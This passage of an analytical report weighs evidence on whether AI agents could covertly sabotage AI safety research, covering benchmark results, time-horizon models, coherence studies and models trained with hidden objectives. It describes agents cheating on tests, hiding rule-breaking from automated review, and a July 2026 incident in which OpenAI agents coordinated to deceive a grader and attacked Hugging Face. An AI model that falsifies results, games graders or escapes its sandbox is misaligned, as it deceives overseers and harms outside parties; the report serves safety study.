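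METR also objected to the survey's wording. The survey began with a statement that it would help Anthropic rule the capability in or out, and one table referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, based on METR's own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible report of the model doing so. The survey is weak evidence of inability, since even unanimous answers would have left a substantial chance that the model could do the job.

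Anthropic also repeats one engineering test with every model it releases. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make that code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. As on RE-Bench, it can time its code after every change. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and that Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the comparison between models is more informative than the 52-fold figure itself.

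Another of Anthropic's tests comes closer to measuring research judgement. From real sessions in which its researchers had worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, Anthropic picked out 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's step in 51 per cent of comparisons and Mythos Preview's in 64 per cent.

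Those percentages overstate the models' ability, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the person went wrong. At 127 other moments, when the person's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. The improvement between models is still informative, provided that the judge, itself a Claude model, doesn't simply favour the way newer Claude models write. Anthropic thinks people remain better at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were weak in much the same areas.

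Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work are harder to interpret. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, puts the speed-up in staff labour at about 1.55 times, with low confidence. Benzinga reports that by August Anthropic did not believe its AI research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. An agent can save people a lot of time on parts of a project without being able to carry out the whole project.

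In September Anthropic published an estimate of how much of the work Claude "leads". It used a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains how Anthropic applied the scale. At level 3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5 it works fully autonomously.

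Anthropic found from Slack messages and other internal records that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and that more than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting figure as 1 per cent in March, so nearly all of the increase came within about five months. Anthropic rated none of the work it measured as fully autonomous.

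This index is better evidence that agents have the opportunity to sabotage research than that they have the ability. An agent could lead every task in a project while a person decided what those tasks should be. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which it calls substantially stronger than Opus 4.8, Anthropic concluded in July that the model was "not close to substituting" for the company's research scientists and engineers. But someone who supervises from a high-level prompt sees less of how the agent reached a result. In its February report, Anthropic considered serious harm from sabotage very unlikely where models were unreliable at complex work and people were heavily involved in reviewing it, but highly plausible where models routinely did significant technical work with very little oversight, depending also on the models' goals and on monitoring. The index suggests that Anthropic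 itself is moving away from heavy human involvement.

### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that people direct and that can complete clearly specified pieces of research, including some that would take a skilled person several days. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI aims to have a fully fledged automated researcher by March 2028.

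OpenAI based the announcement on its own measurements. It used an AI agent to judge whether its researchers' coding agents had succeeded at their tasks, and grouped the tasks by how long each would probably take a person. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention. That figure excludes tasks that failed even with human help.

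This is consistent with the claim to have built an intern, since the definition allows for human direction, but it shows that OpenAI's agents often did not work independently, even on tasks shorter than a typical research project. Some interventions may have happened because the researcher changed their mind, not because the agent needed help, which would make the agents look less independent than they were. If an agent were sabotaging the work, each intervention would give a person a chance to notice something odd before the work was finished.

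However, people can't follow all of the work that closely. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human labour. Its agents had also taken on more kinds of task since January, including technical help and monitoring experiments. High-level planning was still a minimal part of what they wrote.

### Automated safety research

Agents have done best at research when people have turned the question into a score. In April 2026 Anthropic reported giving a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent over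 800 combined hours, and the work cost roughly 18,000 dollars. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested a similar approach on ten faults in model behaviour, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with harmful requests. Deception is also the subject of the invented project, so this is close to the kind of work in which research sabotage would matter. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the earlier literature and results, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper on it. Once an automated monitor had approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about half an hour. A separate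 program then scored the model on three to five safety tests.

On each test, a method's score is the share of the possible improvement it achieved, calculated as on RE-Bench but with a perfect score in place of the expert's reference solution. If the original model answered honestly 60 per cent of the time and the trained one 80 per cent, the method achieved half of the possible improvement. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares (for three tests, the cube root of their product), which rewards agents for methods that reduce the fault on every test. A method that scored 0.5 on two tests and zero on the third would score zero overall. A method also failed if it significantly harmed the model's general abilities.

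For all ten faults, the agents' best method improved the model on a further test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Starting new runs from a researcher's idea did not improve their results.

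The comparison favours the agents because they could revise a method after seeing its score, while the human researchers submitted their ideas without testing them. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck in the scoring raises it. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues do not treat the comparison as a direct contest. They also excluded the 2.4 per cent of 1,601 agent runs in which their monitors detected cheating, including attempts to hide a broken rule from the automated review.

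The same model, Opus 4.8, failed on both unpublished papers. Chen and colleagues had already chosen what to measure, and their agents learned within about an hour whether an idea had worked. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide what would count as a good answer. The contrast suggests that current agents can make real progress in safety research without much research judgement, as long as people supply a reliable measure of success.

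### Whether spoiling a result takes less judgement than producing one

Weak judgement should limit a saboteur that has to choose which results to corrupt. Most results in a project have little influence on its conclusion, and changing the wrong one would increase the risk of detection without affecting the conclusion. The false result also has to persuade people. The detector agent produced the sort of conclusion that could lead a team to abandon a useful line of work, but an expert reader dismissed it. An agent that can't tell a fatal objection from a trivial one would also struggle to anticipate what reviewers will check.

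The opposing view is that a saboteur doesn't need most of the abilities those agents lacked. It doesn't need an original idea or a publishable paper, and it can leave a failed approach as it is. Some wrong results take no skill to produce. Suppose the training method in the invented project cut deceptive answers from 20 per cent to 12. A test on 50 conversations per model would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in five, while a test on 400 would find it almost nine times in ten. An honest agent that stopped at 50 would usually report no clear effect, and a careless reader might conclude that the method was useless. The agents in the shadow evaluations abandoned hypotheses on similarly thin evidence without intending to mislead.

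*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even without deliberate sabotage, automated safety research could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, because much of the research consists of "fuzzy" tasks whose results are hard to check. If honest agents can mislead their developers this way, a dishonest agent would not need exceptional research judgement to do so, though it would need more judgement to make the errors favour a particular conclusion.

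People may also supply some of the judgement that a saboteur lacks. When a developer asks an agent to test a safeguard, the agent learns from the request that the result matters. Chen and colleagues briefed their agents on the fault to fix and the tests that would measure it, but a separate program computed the scores and kept the final test out of the agents' reach. A clear measure of success makes the important result easier for an agent to identify, but it also lets the developer measure that result without relying on the agent.

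The argument that spoiling is easier is therefore most convincing for delay and for false negatives, such as a report that a good safeguard doesn't work. It is weaker for a false positive like the one in the invented project, where the agent must choose a believable figure and colleagues will build on it. None of these studies asked an agent to spoil a project, so they give only indirect evidence on either point. Anthropic's next-step test suggests that successive models are getting better at the judgement a false positive requires.

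Agents' honest attempts at open-ended research are often bad, which makes deliberately bad work harder to spot. But colleagues who expect bad work have little reason to rely on it, so a spoiled result mainly wastes their time. As the honest work improves, colleagues will have more reason to trust agents' findings, and a false finding could then do much more damage.

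## How reliability falls as tasks get longer

An agent with sound research judgement still has to carry out its plan, and a longer plan gives it more chances to make a mistake it can't undo. METR measures this with time horizons, the length of task an agent can complete at a given success rate. At METR's headline rate of 50%, the best agents of 2026 can complete tasks that would take a skilled person about two working days. Sabotage that has to stay hidden needs a much higher success rate, and the horizon at that rate is far shorter and its estimate far less certain.

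### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its current suite has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from a second to more than 20 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled professionals on most of the tasks and uses the geometric mean of the successful times on each task as that task's length. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate. An agent then attempts each task six to eight times, and each attempt either passes or fails.

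METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with task length on a logarithmic scale, so that going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length in human time, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which *p* is 80%, or *h* × (1/4)<sup>1/*β*</sup>. If *β* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

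A time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can complete, not how long the agent can keep running, and agents usually finish several times faster than people do. Difficulty is measured by how long the task takes people who are new to the project, and they take longer than someone who knows it well. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier work. A 16-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean an agent can replace two days of a researcher's normal work.

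On the version of the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January, GPT-4, from 2023, had a 50% horizon of three and a half minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, reached one hour, GPT-5 about three and a half hours, and Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, five hours and 20 minutes. In March METR corrected a statistical error, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of just under 12 hours. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of 16 hours or more. The confidence intervals often run from half the estimate to twice it. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from late 2025, METR estimated two hours and 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 minutes to nearly six hours.

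METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. None of these tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, so once an agent succeeds at many of the longest ones, few harder tasks remain to show where its success rate drops to half. The estimate then depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. METR (2026) demonstrated this in March by counting every Opus 4.6 attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. Although this improved the model's record, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because the curve could drop more steeply without failures on short tasks. Leaving out the public tasks, which include RE-Bench, lowered the original estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes.

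Cheating can distort an estimate even more. In June METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the agent exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. It usually marks such attempts as failures, which gives a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raises the estimate above 270 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because METR then has no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

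An agent that cheats on a 20-hour task may or may not have been able to do it honestly, so none of the three rules recovers its real ability. METR does not consider any of the figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, and believed from these that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly more capable than competing models. The 11.3-hour figure does not establish an upper limit on what the model can do.

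### The success rate that covert work needs

An agent that completes an honest task half the time is already useful, because its developer can run it again or ask for a correction. A saboteur can't retry without being noticed, so it needs a high chance of succeeding the first time at every step its plan depends on. Suppose a plan has five such steps and success at each is independent of the others. An agent that succeeds at each step half the time completes the plan 3 per cent of the time. That rises to 33 per cent if its chance of success at each step is 80 per cent, and to 95 per cent if its chance is 99 per cent.

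METR reports time horizons for success rates of 50 and 80 per cent, but not 99 per cent. Measuring a 99 per cent horizon accurately would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Any 99 per cent figure has to come from a model of how success falls as tasks get longer.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest such model, a constant hazard rate. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of a fatal failure in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need. The chance of success then halves at regular intervals, like the amount of a radioactive substance:

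*P*(*t*) = 2<sup>−*t*/*T*</sup>

*T* is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. This pattern would arise if a long task consisted of many subtasks, all of which the agent had to get right, and agents seldom recovered from mistakes. Ord found that this curve fitted METR's 2025 data about as well as the logistic curve, with one adjustable number instead of two.

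For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the model predicts:

80% horizon = 16 × log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.80) = 16 × 0.322 ≈ 5.2 hours

99% horizon = 16 × log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.99) = 16 × 0.0145 ≈ 0.23 hours, or 14 minutes

METR measured an 80% horizon of only 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, so its success rate falls earlier than a constant hazard would predict. Hamilton (2026) found signs of the same pattern in METR's data on other models. He fitted a Weibull curve, which lets the risk of failure change during a task:

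*P*(*t*) = 2<sup>−(*t*/*T*)<sup>*k*</sup></sup>

This is Ord's model if *k* is 1, but if *k* is below 1, the risk is highest at the start and falls as the agent progresses. Hamilton estimated that *k* was below 1 for every agent, and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. For humans it was about 0.37, which suggests that people who get through the early part of a task rarely fail later, while agents go on failing at a higher background rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that his assumption of a constant rate was probably wrong. He noted that this probably makes the 99% horizon shorter than he had suggested, because more of the risk falls on short tasks.

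The table compares the constant-hazard prediction with two curves drawn through both of Mythos Preview's measured points, taking its 50% horizon as exactly 16 hours.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 5 h 9 min (predicted) | 14 min |
| Logistic | 3 h 6 min (measured) | 4 min |
| Weibull, with *k* = 0.69 | 3 h 6 min (measured) | 2 min |

All of the 99% figures are extrapolations, and Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". They start from a 50% horizon of 16 hours, which is a lower bound. If the 50% horizon were 32 hours and the 80% horizon stayed at 3 hours 6 minutes, the constant-hazard estimate would double to 28 minutes, but the logistic estimate would fall below one minute because the curve through the two points would be flatter. Hamilton found that the logistic and Weibull curves fit the existing data about equally well, and he thinks that telling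 them apart at very high success rates could take more than 10,000 tasks.

There is some dispute even about the 80% horizons. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis by an outside statistician, argued that they are roughly ten times too long because METR ignores how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. In the comments, people who work with METR replied that its curve already accounts for this variation, and the author conceded that the reanalysis had misdescribed METR's method. One of the commenters had built a similar model and obtained 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. METR likewise found in March that reasonable alternative curves could as much as double the 80% horizon for recent models. The reanalysis is therefore a weak reason to assume that agents are much less reliable than METR reports.

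The variation in difficulty matters mainly because an agent that kept to tasks it was good at could be far more reliable than a 99% horizon of a few minutes implies. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR's GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Failures that cluster like this are not the random accidents that the constant-hazard model assumes. As Ord had warned, mixing easy and hard tasks can also make the risk of failure appear to fall over time when it is constant within each task. But eight attempts at a task can't establish reliability that high, because an agent with a true success rate of 90% would pass all eight 43% of the time.

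### Whether earlier mistakes breed later ones

METR's longer tasks also tend to be harder, so its results can't isolate the effect of length. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task in which every step is equally easy. The model has a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn it receives one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. It needs no plan or outside knowledge. Most of the models got the first step right almost every time. But without written reasoning, even the best model in that test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by the fifteenth turn.

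Some decline is unavoidable if errors are independent and the model never corrects them. A model that gets each step right with probability *p* will complete *H* steps with probability *s*, where

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has about a 50 per cent chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9 per cent, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps, so a small gain in accuracy per step greatly increases the length of task it can complete.

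The models did worse than this formula predicts, because their accuracy per step also fell over the course of the task. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced a chosen share of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones and measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more of the earlier answers were wrong, the more new errors the model made. Larger models stayed more accurate after a long series of correct answers, but their own past mistakes still made them more likely to err.

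Models trained to reason before answering did not show this effect. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong, perhaps because they worked out each turn afresh. Reasoning also increased the number of steps a model could carry out in one turn. When Sinha and colleagues supplied many words at once, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add up more than six without writing out its reasoning. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176, with at least 80 per cent accuracy.

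A saboteur might not get the full benefit, because it can't openly write out the part of its plan it wants to hide. If hidden planning resembles the addition task, an agent could carry out thousands of honest steps but only a handful of covert ones. That is a large assumption, since adding numbers is much simpler than research and involves no choice between actions. Sinha and colleagues also examined failed runs from three more realistic agent benchmarks, and judged that 20 to 48 per cent of the failures resembled the effect they had found. They caution that it is hard to identify the wrong steps objectively in such tasks.

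Later experiments gave mixed results. *LEAD* (2026) found that accuracy still falls rapidly over long runs of simple steps in puzzles and algorithms. The main remedy, isolating the steps from one another, helped more than shortening the text the model had to read. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) found that agents that reason one step at a time rarely recover from an early error, while agents that compare possible sequences of future steps recover consistently. Such an error can ruin a run even if the agent makes no others. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, cites simulated business runs in which results varied widely instead of declining smoothly.

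However, *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) reported in September that a model had computed an MD5 hash, a digital fingerprint, through a chain of 196 tool calls. Each call depended on earlier results, so one uncorrected error would normally make the answer wrong. If errors were independent, a model would need to get more than 99.6 per cent of the steps right to complete such a chain half the time. Long runs can therefore succeed, at least where exact rules determine each step. Research has fewer such rules, and an agent that starts with a poor approach may never switch to a better one.

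### What everyday slips show about hidden goals

Anthropic took Opus 4.6's everyday mistakes, such as getting dates wrong and deleting files, as indirect evidence that the model could not reliably hide misaligned goals. These mistakes often occurred in settings such as agentic coding, where Anthropic had heavily optimised the model to perform well. Anthropic also saw no plausible way for a model at this level to become reliable enough at hiding such goals without extensive training for that purpose, which the company had not done.

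The inference depends on a model that is careless in everyday work also being careless in concealment, which may not be the case. A wrong date in a coding session does little harm if the agent or the user can correct it, so training that rewards only the final result would give a model little reason to avoid such slips. The same model might be much more careful when a single mistake would end its plan.

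Hiding a goal also differs from completing a long task, because much of the time the agent only has to behave as an honest one would. An ordinary mistake, such as a wrong date, wouldn't expose the goal. Suppose a model makes a slip that would expose its hidden goal in one interaction out of 10,000. Over 1,000 monitored interactions, it has a 90 per cent chance of making no such slip. Over 100,000, it would make about ten on average, and would almost certainly make at least one. Anthropic's argument is therefore strongest against a goal that influences the model nearly everywhere, and much weaker against one that affects it only in rare conditions. The argument also depends on someone recognising the slip.

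The deleted files are some evidence against the idea that the model is careful whenever errors have serious consequences, since a user can't always recover a file. But the user bears that loss, so the deletions don't show how the model would act if its own plan were at risk. A better test would compare how often one agent makes mistakes on similar tasks when the consequences are minor and when they are serious. Anthropic describes the mistakes without saying how often they occurred, and it removed some of the supporting detail to protect its intellectual property.

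An agent that was careful only at dangerous moments would have to recognise those moments, and if it did so in its chain of thought, a monitor could read it. Anthropic's staff also reported that Opus 4.6 had trouble managing week-long tasks by itself and keeping track of large codebases. Compared with a wrong date, these weaknesses are more direct evidence that the model would struggle to sustain a long covert project, but we can infer little from them about whether it could carry out a single short act.

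## Whether agents stay coherent within a task and across many

To carry out a covert project that lasts for weeks, an agent must stay on course within each session (behavioural coherence) and pursue the same aim from one session to the next (goal coherence), and it can do either without the other.

In the invented project, suppose the agent decides to report that the training method cut deceptive answers to 8 per cent. Over three days it alters the results file, redraws the charts and writes the paper so that everything agrees. A week later the developer starts a new session of the same model for a follow-up study, and this session honestly reports that the method does nothing, which exposes the false result. The first session was behaviourally coherent, but the model has no goal coherence. Now suppose a different model tries to favour the method in every session but loses track of its changes,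 so that its paper gives 8 per cent while its results file still gives 19. This model has goal coherence, but an attentive reader will catch it the first time.

### Running a simulated business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether an agent stays coherent over a very long task made up of easy steps. The agent runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. A full run takes more than 20 million tokens (words or parts of words), far more than the models' context windows could hold. Since a capable model can do each of these jobs in isolation, a collapse after months of simulated trading suggests a loss of coherence rather than a lack of skill.

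Some of the models tested in early 2025 made money in most runs, but every model failed in some runs. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders they had placed, or got stuck in loops of irrelevant behaviour from which they rarely recovered. The failures did not cluster around when the context window filled up, so a shortage of memory does not seem to explain them.

Those models are several generations old. The same developers' Vending-Bench 2 extends the simulation to a year, and in its Arena version several agents compete, each running one machine. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench 2 before releasing the model. The company's February report mentions the test because it revealed mildly concerning behaviour that Anthropic would not have anticipated from its main alignment assessment, not because the model broke down.

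How much money an agent makes is only a rough measure of coherence. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test in which agents run vending operations at several sites, argues that final outcomes alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. A coherent agent may earn little because it consistently applies a bad pricing policy for a year, while an erratic agent may earn a lot through shrewd decisions. Vending-Bench also gives the agent one openly stated objective. A saboteur would have to stay consistent in both its assigned work and its hidden work, and a high balance is no evidence that an agent can do that.

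### How much of a model's error is random

A different way to study coherence is to give a model the same task many times and see whether it fails in the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate two components of a model's error. Bias is the distance between its average answer and the correct one. Variance is the scatter of its individual answers around that average. For squared errors,

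error = bias<sup>2</sup> + variance

and the study's measure of incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

incoherence = variance / error

A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a value of 1 means its mistakes cancel out on average. The table applies the formula to three imaginary agents. Each runs the same experiment four times and reports the treated model's rate of deceptive answers. The true rate is 19 per cent.

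| Rates reported in four runs (%) | Bias<sup>2</sup> | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8, 8 | 121 | 0 | 121 | 0 |
| 8, 30, 8, 30 | 0 | 121 | 121 | 1 |
| 8, 19, 19, 19 | 7.6 | 22.7 | 30.3 | 0.75 |

The first two agents are equally inaccurate, but only the first would consistently push its developer towards one conclusion. Hägele and colleagues associate high bias with steady pursuit of the wrong objective, and high variance with failures that more closely resemble industrial accidents.

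They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, an openly available family of models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, questions about the model's attitudes to AI safety, and SWE-bench, in which agents fix faults in real software. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. On SWE-bench, they recorded which automatic checks each attempt passed and measured how far that pattern was from passing every check. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that compares probabilities instead of squared distances, and other versions gave similar results.

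Across these tasks, incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. This could be partly because models reason longer about harder questions. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to the same question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The longer half was substantially more incoherent, although about equally accurate. The same was true of SWE-bench attempts with more actions than usual. This still does not prove that length causes incoherence, since a run may become long because the agent has already gone wrong and is trying to recover. When the team instead told models to reason for longer, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

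The effect of model size depended on the task. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on general-knowledge questions of every difficulty, and their errors on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, the share of error due to variance stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks ended up closer to that point, but bias shrank much faster with size than variance did, so the networks seemed to learn the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

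The study predicts from these results that advanced AI will sometimes cause accidents through unpredictable misbehaviour but is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. If so, sustained sabotage is less likely. There are several reasons to doubt that the results support this conclusion.

Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. Suppose a small model has an error of 100, with 50 from variance, and a larger model has an error of 10, with 8 from variance. Incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.8, but the random part of the error falls from 50 to 8. The larger model is much more dependable, so a saboteur that needs every step to work would do better with it.

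The tasks are also poorly suited to revealing goals. A model may give varying answers to a hard chemistry question because it doesn't know the answer. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with a well-defined correct result because they can't calculate bias without one, and they acknowledge that extracting hidden goals is a separate problem. They also assume that training rewarded roughly the right thing on these tasks. They worry that bias would come to dominate as models improve where training rewards the wrong thing. For open-ended safety questions, they converted the answers to numerical representations and measured only how much these differed, so two answers that express the same intention in different words may count as somewhat inconsistent.

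The table's third agent is honest in three runs and falsifies the fourth, and the formula scores it as mostly incoherent. If an agent falsifies a random fraction *q* of its runs by the same amount and is otherwise exactly right, its incoherence is 1 − *q*, so a saboteur that acted once in a hundred runs would score 0.99. Anthropic worries about models that wait for good opportunities, and on this measure that kind of behaviour could look like noise.

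The results are more useful as evidence about execution. Averaging many answers reduces variance in proportion to their number, as the team confirmed with o4-mini, but a saboteur with only one attempt can't average. However, the models in the study date from 2025, and nobody has published the same measurements for the agents that now work for days at a time.

### Models that researchers trained to misbehave

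Evidence about goal coherence has to come from models with a misaligned goal, or at least from attempts to create one. Anthropic has trained such models for research, and its February report draws on three of these efforts. In one, the model had learned to cheat on training tasks and went on to misbehave more widely. It sometimes acted unacceptably, but its behavior was inconsistent across settings. Anthropic concluded that it had a general tendency to misbehave rather than a coherent misaligned goal.

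Another group of models had learned to lie about certain kinds of information, but they readily admitted to lying when questioners pressed them. In the third effort, researchers used what Anthropic calls heavy-handed training to give a model a coherent hidden objective. The model still readily confessed the objective until the researchers trained it further, and intensively, to avoid being caught.

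Anthropic treats these difficulties as some evidence that small departures from its normal training are unlikely to produce a coherent or subtle saboteur by accident. This evidence is limited because it comes from older models, mainly Claude Haiku 3.5 through Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic says Opus 4.6 is more capable and coherent than these, and developers have released stronger models since. If inconsistency between settings was partly a general weakness of older models, it may fade as models improve, whatever their goals.

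The third effort also supports the opposite conclusion. After a lot of work, the researchers produced a model that had a hidden objective and did not readily reveal it. The difficulty was therefore in the training, and the experiment does not show that language models are incapable of holding such an aim. Anthropic's argument is about how likely such a model is to arise, which is closer to a question of inclination than of capability. To find out what a coherently misaligned model could do, a developer would have to build one from a recent model and test it on many unrelated tasks.

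### What notes and parallel copies change

All copies of a model have the same weights, so a disposition created by training is present in every copy, even if the copies never communicate. But the weights don't record the details of a plan made during a session. If last week's session reported 8 per cent, a new session can't stay consistent with that report unless it finds the figure somewhere, such as in a code comment, a message on a shared system, or a memory file that the scaffold saves at the end of one session and loads at the start of the next.

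A later session then only has to read the aim in the notes and go along with it. This could work even between different models, as long as the second one accepted what it read. However, overseers could read the notes too.

Running many copies at once lets them divide up a large job, but it also makes it more likely that one will reveal the plan. Suppose each copy that learns of a plan has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting it to a person. If 700 copies learn of it and decide independently, the chance that none reports it is 0.999<sup>700</sup>, or about 50 per cent. But copies of one model are unlikely to decide independently, so nearly all of them may stay silent or nearly all may report it. Until the summer of 2026, there was little evidence from outside the laboratory about which to expect.

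### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research.

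The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and return a piece of text as proof. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents from 7 July and allowed some to run for days. It intended to isolate them from one another. Many had tasks that were impossible as specified. OpenAI reports in its account of the incident that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model.

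On the evening of 8 July, an agent with one of these impossible tasks found that it could leave messages in a shared service and asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to 11–13 July. About 95 per cent of the agents ran an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

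The agents were trying to pass the test, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the proof text without breaking into anything. They could have received full marks by submitting the text they already had, because OpenAI's scoring did not involve reading transcripts. But they had inferred from a published paper that a grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. They put most of their effort into trying to deceive or tamper with this grader, and attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how the grader worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 appeared to be seeking access to the grader or information about it. This count comes from an AI-assisted analysis that Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check in detail.

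These agents behaved far more coherently than those in the vending-machine runs of 2025. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. One agent passed its notes to another that had the same task and a larger budget. The second agent then divided work among hundreds of others, giving out roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents kept backups of their notes, and some spoiled their own chance of passing to run an experiment that would inform the rest.

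Coordination was also often poor. Agents overwrote one another's work and mistakenly posted under one another's names. One gave the others about 40 seconds to object before taking a risky step. Another announced a pattern in the system's restarts based on very little data, and the others soon disproved it. In the largest failure, hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist. It is unclear how long they would have continued. Many, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because some outside process shut them down.

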